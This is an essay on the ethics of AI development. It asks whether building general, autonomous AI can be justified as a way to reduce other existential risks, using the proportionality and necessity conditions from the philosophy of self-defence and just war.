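# Necessity and less risky alternatives as conditions on justifying AI risk

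## The argument that AI's dangers are worth accepting to reduce other dangers

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most of the intellectual work people now do. Some of the people building it think it could be catastrophic for everyone. A common defence of going ahead anyway is that the risk is worth taking because the world already faces other dangers that could wreck civilisation, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and a capable enough AI might help prevent them.

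People made arguments of this kind long before AI. A general who shells a town to stop a massacre, or a laboratory that grows a dangerous virus to study it, exposes some people to harm to prevent a greater harm. In the ethics of war, public health and hazardous research, justifying a grave risk requires both a good result and the absence of a less risky way to get enough of that result. Whether the case for AI meets the second condition depends on the kind of AI proposed and on what people could do instead.

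### The terms

General AI means AI that can do most intellectual work across most fields, from drafting contracts to checking engineering calculations. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence if it far exceeds human ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a demanding version of the idea, taking as its reference point a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

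Autonomous AI plans and acts over long periods with little human direction, like a builder who has the keys and a month's budget and doesn't check with the owner before every cut. Autonomy and generality don't always occur together. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little autonomy and no generality, while a chatbot that only answers questions, but on any subject, is closer to the reverse.

A narrow AI tool is built for one bounded kind of task, and people direct it and use its output. Satellite navigation, for example, proposes a route while the driver drives the car. A narrow tool can still be very capable. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, cannot run a company or plan a war, but Shah and colleagues judge that it understands proteins far better than any human does.

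The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover, as they can from a car theft but not from a fatal crash. An existential risk affects all of humanity and rules out recovery. Extinction is the obvious example, but Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on the subject, also described in an interview with Fitch a collapse that leaves people foraging forever and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

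The definition excludes many terrible events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity eventually recovers, such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom's 2002 paper likewise does not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential. Weighing AI's chance of causing extinction against the chance of any very bad pandemic therefore makes AI look better than it should, because the second figure includes pandemics that humanity would survive.

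### The five premises

Written out, the defence has five premises.

1. Humanity faces substantial existential risk from sources other than AI.
2. General, autonomous AI would reduce that risk.
3. The reduction is large enough to justify the risk that AI itself adds.
4. No less risky means would achieve enough of the same reduction.
5. Waiting would not do better.

Therefore, building such AI now is justified.

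Bostrom has been making versions of this case for more than twenty years. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) reproduces a passage from a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against a broad range of threats. He wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that "getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks". He also argued that superintelligence would speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules, a prominent worry at the time), whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

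The introduction to Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) states premises 1 and 2. Bostrom takes AI's dangers seriously but denies that a safe baseline exists, and describes the choice as one "between different risky trajectories". If people forgo superintelligence, he argues, they will go on dying of disease and old age, and humanity will still face an existential risk that he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. If they build it, they take on unprecedented risks from AI in exchange for a chance to remove or greatly reduce these other dangers. The benefits he lists include advice on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help in coordinating efforts to avoid war, and ways to counter new bioweapons.

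*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not make the whole five-step argument, though. Bostrom's calculations concern the life expectancy of people alive today, and much of the gain comes from curing ageing, which is not an existential risk. He leaves the analysis of existential risk for later work because, according to a preface to the forum version, the text was already too long. He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. His rough advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause before full deployment.

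In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) makes the argument without appealing to life extension. Binder writes that superintelligent systems could defend humanity against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and malicious AI, so deciding when to deploy them means weighing the danger of deployment against that protection.

The first of the five premises is the easiest to accept. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, but that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with a new arms race possible. COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in the world's institutions, but it had also spurred new vaccine technology, a gain in protection that did not require general AI.

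Premise 2 is less certain than it looks. Nielsen inserted the comment "not obvious at all" into Bostrom's old passage, since AI would make the other dangers worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Bostrom himself writes that, just before superintelligence, specialised systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. The other risks might therefore rise before they fall. The protection he describes also comes from *aligned* superintelligence, meaning a system that reliably pursues what people intend, so it arrives only if the dangerous part, building such a system, has already gone well. Nielsen still finds it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop protective technology, though he calls the prospect unsettling. Premise 2 seems credible for a system that works as its builders hope,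 but much less certain for the period before such a system exists.

### Why AI's own risk needs justifying

General AI needs an elaborate defence because its own developers do not claim that it is safe. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, expect that it could pose a risk of "severe harm", meaning harm serious enough to damage humanity significantly, and they name existential risks as clear examples. They also find it plausible that developers will have powerful systems by 2030. For most technologies, they favour releasing a product in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They reject that method for severe harms because waiting to observe even one would be unacceptable.

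They compare general AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for general AI. One way would be to understand a finished system well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, but Shah and colleagues say the field is far from being able to do so. A developer who goes ahead is therefore taking a risk that nobody has ruled out, and has to justify it.

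Other recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction from superintelligence, Adler notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have classed their own systems as reaching new levels of risk, though these fall well short of superintelligence. Grey and Segerie report that in summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, graded seven AI companies on their planning against existential risk and gave none of them above a D. A campaigning organisation's grades are weak evidence of how likely disaster is, but better evidence that the companies have not shown the risk to be under control.

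Defenders of the argument also don't rely on the risk being small. In Bostrom's models, even quite high chances of disaster can be acceptable, and he compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal illness. But unlike a patient who risks their own life by agreeing to surgery, a developer who launches general AI risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. Shah and colleagues concede something close to this when they write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide how much harm counts as severe.

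Premise 3 concerns proportionality, which requires that the risk AI adds, compared with doing nothing, not be excessive for the risk it removes. Premises 4 and 5 concern necessity, which requires that building AI now avert enough extra harm to justify its extra risk, compared with each less risky option, including building the same AI later.

An act can be proportionate without being necessary. Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a town of a thousand houses, and a crew lights a second fire to burn off the fuel in its path, which will probably destroy ten houses. The second fire is proportionate. If a bulldozer could cut a firebreak that saved nearly as many houses and burned none, the second fire would still be proportionate, but it would be unnecessary. Similarly, showing that AI removes more existential risk than it adds would not show that anyone should build it now.

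### State risk and step risk

Premise 5 depends on the difference between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, occurs once, during the move to a new situation. If a family lives in a house with faulty wiring, the chance of fire each year is a state risk, and the danger on the day an electrician opens the walls and works on live circuits is a step risk.

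The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses asteroids to illustrate state risk. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. State risks grow with time, so they give a reason to hurry. Step risks give no general reason to hurry or to delay, because they depend on how well people manage a change. The entry offers AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk.

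On this picture, building general AI means accepting one step risk to end or shrink several state risks. Binder compares this to geoengineering, which might permanently reduce the danger from climate change but could cause a catastrophe if deployed badly. In the model, waiting improves humanity's chances for as long as a year's delay raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the other dangers reduce the chance of survival that year. If a year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 per cent, waiting is better unless the other dangers carry more than about a 1.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over that year.

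One difficulty with this picture is that AI may not be a single step. Nielsen points out that making one system safe does not make other systems safe, including those a rival builds and those small teams can build a few years later with modest resources. If so, some of AI's risk is a state risk too, and a successful first launch would not end it unless the first system could also contain later systems. Bostrom grants that the launch may be gradual, with no definite moment, but he thinks the main considerations still apply.

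The other difficulty concerns the state risks that AI is supposed to end. Binder argues that if the yearly background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually deploy superintelligence however dangerous it is, since a constant yearly risk is certain to bring catastrophe eventually. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but people can lower a state risk without taking a dangerous step. Bostrom's 2002 paper says that if astronomers spotted an approaching asteroid in time, there would be a good chance of diverting it with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb, which doesn't require general AI. How far the same holds for pandemics and nuclear war is a question for premise 4, and the answer also affects premise 5, because the lower the background risk, the less dangerous it is to wait.

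Premise 4 is also the one its defenders have argued for least. Bostrom makes a detailed case for premise 5 by examining delay at length. In his introduction, however, he presents only two paths, forgoing superintelligence or developing it, and on the first path the other dangers keep growing. He does not describe there a world that forgoes or postpones general AI while using narrow tools and arms control to reduce those dangers. Later he allows that effective anti-ageing therapies, whether from specialised AI or ordinary medical progress, could push the best launch date back considerably. He makes this point about ageing, but the reasoning applies more widely, because once a safer source supplies part of the benefit, less remains to justify the risk of hurrying.

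## What necessity means in the ethics of self-defence and war

Philosophers of self-defence mostly agree on when one person may harm another to stop an attack. The attack must be unjustified. There must be a reason to put the defender's interests first, usually that the attacker is responsible for the danger. The force must be proportionate to the threat and necessary to stop it. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) pointed out that philosophers had written a great deal about the other conditions but had generally neglected necessity, and he set out to define it.

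On the usual reading, a harm is necessary when the defender could not stop the threat by doing less harm. If a woman can save her life either by killing her attacker or by breaking his leg, she must break his leg. This definition works well enough when both options are certain to succeed and nobody else is nearby. Lazar adds complications one at a time and revises the definition whenever it gives the wrong answer.

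### Bystanders and hidden buttons

The law of self-defence typically asks only whether the defender did more harm than necessary to the attacker, because that is the harm the defender has to answer for. But suppose a defender can shoot an attacker in the arm or the leg, with the same harm to the attacker either way, and a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. Aiming at the leg is then unnecessary because of the risk to the bystander. To show that this is not just a matter of proportionality, Lazar supposes that the defender is also protecting nine other people. Hurting one bystander to save ten people might well be proportionate, but it would still be unnecessary if a shot at the arm would save the same ten.

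Adding up everyone's harm doesn't work either. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, describes soldiers who can stop two enemy combatants from murdering ten people. They can kill the two combatants, or they can incapacitate them harmlessly in a way that unavoidably kills one bystander. The second option kills fewer people but is clearly wrong, because the combatants are to blame for the threat and the bystander is not involved in it. Lazar therefore weights each harm by the strength of the victim's claim not to suffer it, so a bystander's broken arm counts for more than the attacker's. He calls the result morally weighted harm.

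The definition must also account for what the defender knows. In one of Lazar's cases, a man shoots his attacker dead without knowing that a button hidden under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but necessary given what a reasonable person in his position could have known. In another case, a defender aims at the attacker's leg to spare her life, but the bullet cuts an artery and she dies, while a shot to the head would by a fluke have lodged harmlessly in her skull. A third defender throws a grenade when he could have fired a single shot, but by luck a bystander is unhurt and the attacker survives. If only the facts counted, the defender who aimed at the leg would have used unnecessary force, and the one who threw the grenade would not have.

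Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender. He argues that if options nobody could have known about also counted, lethal self-defence would almost never be permissible, which he calls a very short route to pacifism. In almost every real killing in self-defence there was some less harmful option, such as a shot placed and angled exactly right to disable the attacker.

Lazar leaves open what makes a person's beliefs reasonable and when evidence counts as available. Someone facing a gun has no time to look for less harmful options, but a government that plans a war for six months does, so the same standard presumably demands more of the government. Since nobody can be sure how an act will turn out, Lazar writes about the risk of harm rather than harm itself.

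### When the gentler option might fail

Suppose a defender can either disarm his attacker, which would break one of her ribs, or shoot her dead. Disarming her has a 0.5 chance of saving his life, and shooting her has a 0.9 chance. If he must use the least harmful method that could stop the attack, he must try to disarm her, even if the chance of success were only 0.1. This rule gives almost no weight to the defender's life.

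One repair is to set a minimum chance of success and treat every method above it as equally good, but any minimum looks arbitrary. Another is to let the defender pick the method most likely to work, as long as the harm is proportionate, requiring the gentler method only when two are equally likely to work. The law of war takes a similar approach. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacking force must reject targets where the harm to civilians would be excessive. Among targets that offer a similar military advantage, it must then choose the one that endangers civilians least.

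Lazar finds that this second repair fails when the difference in reliability is small. If disarming the attacker had a 0.85 chance of success instead of 0.5, the rule would still let the defender kill her rather than break her rib, for an extra 0.05 chance of success. It would also let him shoot when the attacker would use a bystander as a shield, if shooting is at least slightly more likely to work and the danger to the bystander is proportionate to the lives at stake. Treating "similar" chances of success as equal, as the law does, only moves the threshold, and new counterexamples arise on either side of it.

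McMahan gives another counterexample, this one to the rule of choosing the most effective proportionate means. Unjust combatants (those fighting for an unjust cause) are about to kill 100 innocent civilians. Soldiers can kill ten of the combatants, which has a 99 per cent chance of saving the civilians. Or they can use a method that is certain to save the civilians and harms no combatants, but kills two bystanders as a side effect. Both options are proportionate, so the rule selects the second. McMahan thinks the first is clearly better. The second saves one more civilian on average, but kills two bystanders.

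McMahan does not conclude that soldiers must always spare bystanders. In another of his cases, one method is certain to save the 100 civilians but kills one bystander, while the other kills no bystander but has only an 80 per cent chance of saving the civilians. The first method saves twenty more of the civilians on average, and he accepts that the bystander's death is not unnecessary harm.

Lazar's final definition handles all these cases by comparing the act with each less harmful option in turn. The act is unnecessary if, compared with even one of those options, the extra risk it removes from the people under threat does not justify the extra morally weighted risk it imposes. In the case of the 0.5 and 0.9 chances, the defender has to ask whether an extra 0.4 chance of surviving justifies killing his attacker instead of breaking her rib.

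The definition doesn't answer that question for him. Lazar says the trade-off is unstructured, meaning that no fixed rule converts one kind of risk into the other. Two people could therefore accept the definition and disagree about a case because they weigh a life or an injury differently. They would still have to agree on which options to compare, and neither could defend a harmful act just by saying it was the most likely to succeed.

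### Comparing options by number

Lazar illustrates the definition with pairs of numbers, [harm inflicted, harm averted], which both represent morally weighted risks. If an option would also harm the defender, for example by breaking his arm, that harm lowers the second number. The more harmful of two options satisfies the necessity condition only if the extra harm it averts is at least as great as the extra harm it inflicts. The first two rows of the table are Lazar's examples.

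| Less harmful option | More harmful option | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted | Does the more harmful option pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 10] | [11, 10] | 1 | 0 | No |
| [10, 10] | [15, 14] | 5 | 4 | No |
| [10, 20] | [15, 22] | 5 | 2 | No |
| [10, 20] | [15, 26] | 5 | 6 | Yes |

In the first row, the extra unit of harm achieves nothing, so anyone would call it unnecessary. The second row is less obvious. The more harmful option averts four more units of harm and no other option on the list would, so in everyday English someone might well call the extra harm necessary. Lazar rejects the option because it inflicts five units to avert those four, which leaves one unit unjustified.

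Neither example fully separates necessity from proportionality, though. Lazar says in a footnote that an option is disproportionate if it inflicts more harm than it averts. That rules out both [11, 10] and [15, 14], even if the defender had no alternative. In the third row, by contrast, the option that inflicts 15 units and averts 22 is proportionate, so the defender could use it if the only alternative were to do nothing. It is unnecessary because another option averts 20 units and inflicts only 10.

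In the last row both options pass, because the gentler one is better than doing nothing and the harsher one adds more protection than harm. Lazar makes the same point with a defender who can shoot his attacker, behead her with a sword, break her arm to disarm her, or do nothing. Beheading and disarming are equally likely to work, and shooting is more likely to work than either. Beheading fails the necessity condition because disarming offers the same chance with much less harm. Disarming passes, and so does shooting if, as Lazar assumes, the better chance of survival justifies killing her. The defender may shoot to maximise his chance of survival, or accept more danger to spare the attacker's life.

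McMahan's version is stricter than Lazar's on this point. Leaving aside costs to the person who acts, he thinks necessity requires the proportionate option that is morally best overall. Normally only one option would qualify, or several that tie. Lazar's rule lets people choose among the options whose extra benefit justifies any extra harm. Neither version lets someone choose a more harmful option simply because it does slightly more good.

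### Comparing an act with doing no harm

The crew that lit a second fire to save a town could have done nothing instead, but sometimes every option does some harm. Lazar describes such a case. An attacker is about to break a man's wrist without justification, and the man is standing on a pressure pad. If he keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts his foot, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Either way, the man's wrist will be safe.

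Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, because the only other option harms the attacker more and protects the wrist no better. But it is disproportionate. To judge proportionality, Lazar compares the act with doing no harm, even though the man in this case can't avoid doing harm. If he could, he would have to accept a broken wrist rather than put someone in hospital for a year.

Lazar concludes that the man ought to lift his foot but that self-defence does not justify it. Lifting it is the lesser of two wrongs. Suppose he could also press harder on the pad and release a third dart, which would give the attacker a bad headache and probably save the wrist. Causing the headache is proportionate. Hospitalising the attacker now also fails the necessity test, because a slightly better chance of saving a wrist does not justify a year in hospital.

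When people can choose to do no harm, as they ordinarily can, an act must be proportionate to be necessary. Necessity requires comparing the act with its alternatives, including doing nothing. Since doing nothing inflicts no harm, the extra harm in that comparison is the whole harm of the act. If the good the act achieves does not justify that harm, the act is disproportionate and therefore also fails the necessity test.

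Even "doing nothing" needs careful definition. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, imagines a nation that plans a very destructive war for a trivial cause and would fight an even worse war if it gave up the first. The prospect of the second war can't make the first proportionate, so he compares a war with what the nation could permissibly do instead and ignores any wrong it would otherwise commit.

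### Harming people who threaten nobody

Much of the argument about necessity concerns harm to attackers. Steinhoff holds that someone who aims to kill another person is not wronged if that person shoots him, even if stepping on his toe would have been enough. Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, take the more common view that necessity limits harm even to attackers. They think that stopping a would-be killer with a large grenade that blows off his arms and legs would be proportionate if there were no other way, but impermissible if a smaller grenade that took off only his left arm would also stop him. Even if Steinhoff is right, his argument depends on the attacker's own attempt to kill, so it gives no permission to do unnecessary harm to a bystander.

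Harm to bystanders must also meet a different standard of proportionality. McMahan calls a person liable to a harm when their responsibility for a threat removes their usual moral protection against that harm. Narrow proportionality limits the harm a defender may do to people who are liable, while wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not, such as civilians near a military target. Two cases in Rodin's *Justifying Harm* fit the distinction. In one, a man kills a villain because that is the only way to save the villain's victim. In the other, a man rushing to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over and badly bruises an innocent bystander.

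Killing the villain has a liability justification, which McMahan says can permit more harm than the act prevents. For instance, a person may be permitted to kill two attackers to save one victim. Bruising the bystander has a lesser-evil justification, which requires that the harm be necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to others who are also not liable.

McMahan tries to say how much greater the benefit must be. He starts from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. McMahan suspects that philosophers have kept the number at five because fewer people would agree if it were three or four. If the only way to stop the trolley were a bomb that also killed a bystander, many people would want it to save more than five lives, because the bomb creates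 a new danger while diverting the trolley only redirects an existing one. Most civilian deaths in war come from such new dangers. McMahan infers that many people's intuitions commit them to requiring that at least six innocent civilians be saved for each one that soldiers kill.

McMahan's figure is rough, and he describes the first step as speculation. Philosophers may have kept the number five out of habit. He also considers more permissive assumptions, on which people may give priority to their own lives and soldiers may extend that priority to their fellow citizens. Soldiers could then kill three enemy civilians for each of their own that they saved, which is eighteen times as many deaths per life saved as the stricter figure allows. He finds the restrictive assumptions more plausible.

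Some apparent benefits don't count towards the total. Suppose soldiers may kill one bystander for every five people they save, and that they can save 100 civilians but would kill 20 bystanders in doing so. If they go in, ten of the soldiers will die unless they kill two more bystanders. McMahan doesn't count these ten among the people saved, because they would be in danger only through their own decision to intervene. The soldiers would therefore be killing 22 people to save 100, which is too many. Counting the ten would make it 22 killed for 110 saved, which is within the limit. If an ambush that they could not have foreseen puts the ten in danger halfway through the mission, McMahan thinks the soldiers may kill the two bystanders, because by then they are choosing whether to save ten people who are already in danger.

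The strict standard also depends on the harm falling on people other than those who benefit. McMahan suggests that when the people harmed are the same as the people helped, the benefit may only need to be as large as the harm. He thinks the two groups are unlikely to be the same in war.

A lesser-evil justification also requires that there was no better option. Uniacke observes that someone who diverts a trolley, killing one person to save five, cannot justify this by the five lives saved if the trolley had an emergency brake that nobody pulled. Lazar thinks that passing the necessity test is probably required for a lesser-evil justification, and may even be enough.

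### Last resort in war

Traditional just war theory requires war to be a last resort. Hurka treats this as the necessity condition applied to the decision to fight. A war may do enough good to outweigh its destruction and still be wrong if diplomacy would have achieved the same good with less destruction. Many opponents of the 2003 Iraq War argued that United Nations inspections could eliminate any weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein had.

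Alternatives to war rarely achieve exactly the same good, and they have drawbacks of their own. Failed negotiations, for example, can give an aggressor time to rearm and so make the eventual war bloodier. Hurka therefore asks whether the extra benefits of war over each alternative justify its extra harms. He counts a war as a last resort only if its balance of benefits over harms is better than that of any alternative.

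Which alternatives count depends on the war's aims. The billions of dollars the United States spent on the 1991 Gulf War might have done more good as development aid to Africa, but Hurka does not count aid as an alternative, because it would not have served the war's aims. The choice of aims can also make a real alternative look inadequate. Before that war, some governments sought a negotiated Iraqi withdrawal from Kuwait, which would probably have involved concessions to Iraq over disputed islands. Such a deal might have been enough if the only aim was to free Kuwait. But the United States and its closest allies also wanted to deter future aggression, and rewarding Iraq would have worked against that.

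Adding aims could make it easy to rule out every alternative, so Hurka restricts which aims count. Deterrence can strengthen the case for a war only if there is already a just cause, such as resisting an invasion. A boost to the economy from military spending doesn't count at all.

Philosophers disagree about whether last resort should be a separate condition. Steinhoff (2023), in *Reply to Critics*, accepts that necessity and proportionality are separate in individual self-defence but argues that just war theory must merge them. According to Uniacke, he reasons that an "insufficiently reliable" means is "thus disproportionate". Uniacke thinks this confuses two questions. Suppose someone finds children suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car and could smash the window with a valuable antique war club. Proportionality concerns whether rescuing the children is worth the damage, which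 it plainly is. Necessity concerns whether something else, such as a screwdriver, would break the glass in time. If a house brick would work just as well, using the club is unnecessary. Smashing the window with the brick to retrieve wilting flowers would be disproportionate.

The two questions had different answers in an 1884 court case. After a shipwreck, Dudley and Stephens killed the cabin boy and ate him to keep themselves and another man alive. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court did not accept that killing the boy was the lesser evil.

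Uniacke says that necessity is mainly a matter of prediction, while proportionality compares values. That fits the brick and the club, but Lazar's harder cases less well. A defender who predicts that disarming has a 0.5 chance of success and shooting a 0.9 chance must still make a value judgement about whether the difference is worth a life. Steinhoff is right to that extent, and a merged condition could give the right answers if it compared war with every alternative as well as with doing nothing. But people might stop after comparing it with doing nothing. Uniacke keeps necessity separate so that decision-makers will look for other means.

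Lazar and McMahan disagree about how strict the condition should be in war. A person under attack at home usually knows who the attacker is and that stopping the attacker will end the threat. A soldier may not know whether the enemy state poses an unjustified threat, and often can't tell which enemy soldiers bear much responsibility for it. Killing any one of them may contribute almost nothing to victory. These uncertainties give more weight to the harm the soldier does and reduce the benefit he can expect. Lazar concludes that applying the standard for self-defence unchanged would justify too little killing in war, so the standard for war must be more permissive. McMahan holds that the same moral principles govern killing in war and outside it. Lazar's argument assumes that a fair number of wars are justified. Someone less sure of that could keep the strict standard and conclude that fewer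 wars are justified.

### Other people's options and other people's lives

Lazar also considers alternatives that no defender could carry out alone. Suppose three people each face a different attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing his attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. If only what each person can do alone matters, all three killings may count as necessary. If the three form the kind of group that can owe a duty together, the killings are unnecessary, because the group has a less harmful option.

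A later article, *Necessity and Other-Defence*, defends a similar result without requiring a group. A careful driver loses control of his car in a freak accident and heads towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by blowing up the car and killing the driver. But someone else will press a button that punctures the tyres, stopping the car and leaving the driver with minor injuries. The article argues that the pedestrian may not kill the driver, because the purpose of defensive harm is to stop a threat, not to punish anyone, and this threat will be stopped with much less harm. If the pedestrian has no way of knowing that help is coming, he may act on the evidence he has.

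Oberman (2020), in *Killing and Rescuing*, widens the range of alternatives much further. On the standard view, an alternative makes killing unnecessary only if it saves the same people from the same threat. Oberman argues that saving them from a different threat, or saving different people, can sometimes make killing unnecessary too. He expects this to have radical implications, since there are many peaceful ways to save people from poverty and disease. On a view like his, a government deciding whether to fight could not ignore African aid just because the aid would not free Kuwait. Hurka's rule makes war easier to justify, because it counts only other ways of achieving the war's aims. Anyone who finds a less harmful way of achieving those aims can argue that the war is unnecessary without settling whether Oberman is right.

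## Applying the defensive test to AI development

Most of the dangers that general AI is supposed to reduce, such as natural pandemics and asteroid impacts, have no attacker. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would have culprits, but an AI disaster would fall on everyone, and nearly all of those people have done nothing to lose their protection against being killed.

### Defence without an attacker

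A developer therefore cannot use a liability justification, which permits harm to people responsible for a threat. A lesser-evil justification is still possible, and McMahan thinks it can occasionally justify even a war against people who have done no wrong. Suppose one state has a famine, and its neighbour could feed it only by imposing great hardship, though not starvation, on the neighbour's own people. The neighbour may be entitled to refuse, but McMahan suggests that the starving state might be justified in seizing the food by force, because this would prevent much greater harm than it caused.

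The necessity condition seems to apply to technology even though philosophers worked it out for cases involving assailants. Self-defence is so permissive because the attacker's responsibility lets the defender give the attacker's interests less weight than his own. If a defender still may not break a guilty person's arm when a bruise would be enough, it would be odd if a company could expose innocent people to a risk of death without looking for a safer method. The people a developer puts at risk are not attackers, so the developer can't give their interests less weight on that ground, and it still has to compare the options.

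Criminal law has a necessity defence for people who choose the lesser evil. In *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"*, Blum (2010) proposed adding a version of it to the laws of war, which currently reject it. Her version would protect a defendant who acted to reduce harm to people other than his own compatriots, could reasonably expect his act to be the direct cause of the reduction, and had no less harmful way to get a similar result. An AI developer would have trouble meeting the directness condition as well as the last one, because general AI would reduce the risk of a pandemic only through a long chain of steps, in which the system has to work as intended and people have to make and use whatever it designs.

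*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* applies just war principles to developing a technology before any fighting starts. The article accepts that states may develop weapons that use AI to identify targets, but argues that they must test them rigorously before deployment and avoid alarming rivals into rushing out untested weapons of their own. Testers should compare the AI with the available alternatives, including a human doing the same task. The parallel is only partial, because a weapon is meant for use against an enemy. But many of the harms the article discusses are accidents and unintended escalation, which also endanger people who have attacked no one.

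McMahan notes that philosophers generally assume a larger benefit is needed to justify harming innocent people as a means to an end than as a side effect. This helps the developer, because an AI disaster would be a side effect.

### People who would both bear the risk and benefit

A bystander hit by a stray bullet usually gains nothing from the shooting, whereas many of the people at risk from general AI would also benefit if it worked. McMahan suggests that equal benefits may be enough when the victims and beneficiaries are the same people, but his example is much milder than offsetting a chance of death with protection against other deaths. In his example, military action costs some enemy civilians money as a side effect, and other action by the same army brings economic gains that offset the losses.

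Bostrom's surgery comparison relies on a similar idea. His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

But treating humanity as a single patient ignores differences between people. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Without a cure for ageing, the old would have less reason to hurry, because a woman of 85 would bear the whole risk of a launch next year but live through very little of the century in which AI was preventing wars and pandemics. Nor does an average show who gains and who loses. Killing 97 per cent of people to give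 the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42, but few people would accept that as a treatment.

A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences. People may want their children to have happy lives or the world not to end, and a count of life-years includes neither preference.

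The lesser-evil standard fits AI better than the equal-benefit standard because some people would gain much less from general AI than they stand to lose, and most have never agreed to the exchange. But McMahan's ratio of five or six lives saved for each one taken is probably too strict, since it comes from cases in which the person killed gains nothing. The right weight for AI's risks relative to its benefits seems to lie between one and five. Equal weight is the most lenient standard a developer could reasonably claim, so a proposal that fails at equal weight also fails at any stricter standard.

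Some of the claimed benefits, such as the protection from malicious AI that Binder mentions, may not count under either standard. In McMahan's view, soldiers can't count their own rescue from a danger they chose to enter. By similar reasoning, developers can't count protection from dangerous AI that would exist only because they built it, though they may be able to count protection from AI that others will build anyway.

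### How the description of the aim changes the verdict

Whether general AI has a less risky alternative depends on what the AI is supposed to achieve. If the aim is fewer pandemics, there are many alternatives, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air. If the aim is to end all existential risk, or to end ageing, it is hard to name anything else that might work.

Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, found the same problem in the rule that war must be a last resort. A state that has lost territory to an invader might recover it by diplomacy. But if the state describes its aim as recovering the territory courageously, only war can achieve it. Oberman rejects that description because a display of courage is not worth a war. His test is to compare two descriptions of an aim and ask whether the difference between them is important enough to the state to be worth fighting for. If it isn't, the state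 must leave that difference out of its aim and consider the alternatives that then become available.

The test supports Oberman's view that peaceful ways of saving people can make a war unnecessary. A state might consider a war to protect up to a million foreigners from a violent regime. If it has no special tie to them, its aim should be to protect the lives and basic wellbeing of up to a million people, whoever they are and whatever threatens them. Relieving poverty could then be an alternative to the war. Oberman doesn't apply this to every war, because a state may have special reason to care about its own territory, which poverty relief cannot recover.

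The defensive test rules out some descriptions of the aim of AI development. "Preventing pandemics with general AI" includes the means in the aim, and using general AI is not worth any risk in itself. "Ending all existential risk with one technology" has the same fault. Separate measures against pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids might reduce the total risk as much as a single system would, and the people in danger have no reason to care how many technologies are used.

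The difference between reducing existential risk and ending it matters, because any remaining risk could still destroy civilisation. But if other measures would halve the risk, ending it would remove only the other half, and a developer would have to show that this further reduction justified the danger of general AI. General AI would not end all existential risk either, since launching it would add some. Anyone who rejects the alternatives because they would not end all existential risk should therefore reject general AI too.

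It is better to state the aim as an amount of risk to remove. People can then compare options that remove different amounts, as Hurka does with wars in *Proportionality and Necessity*.

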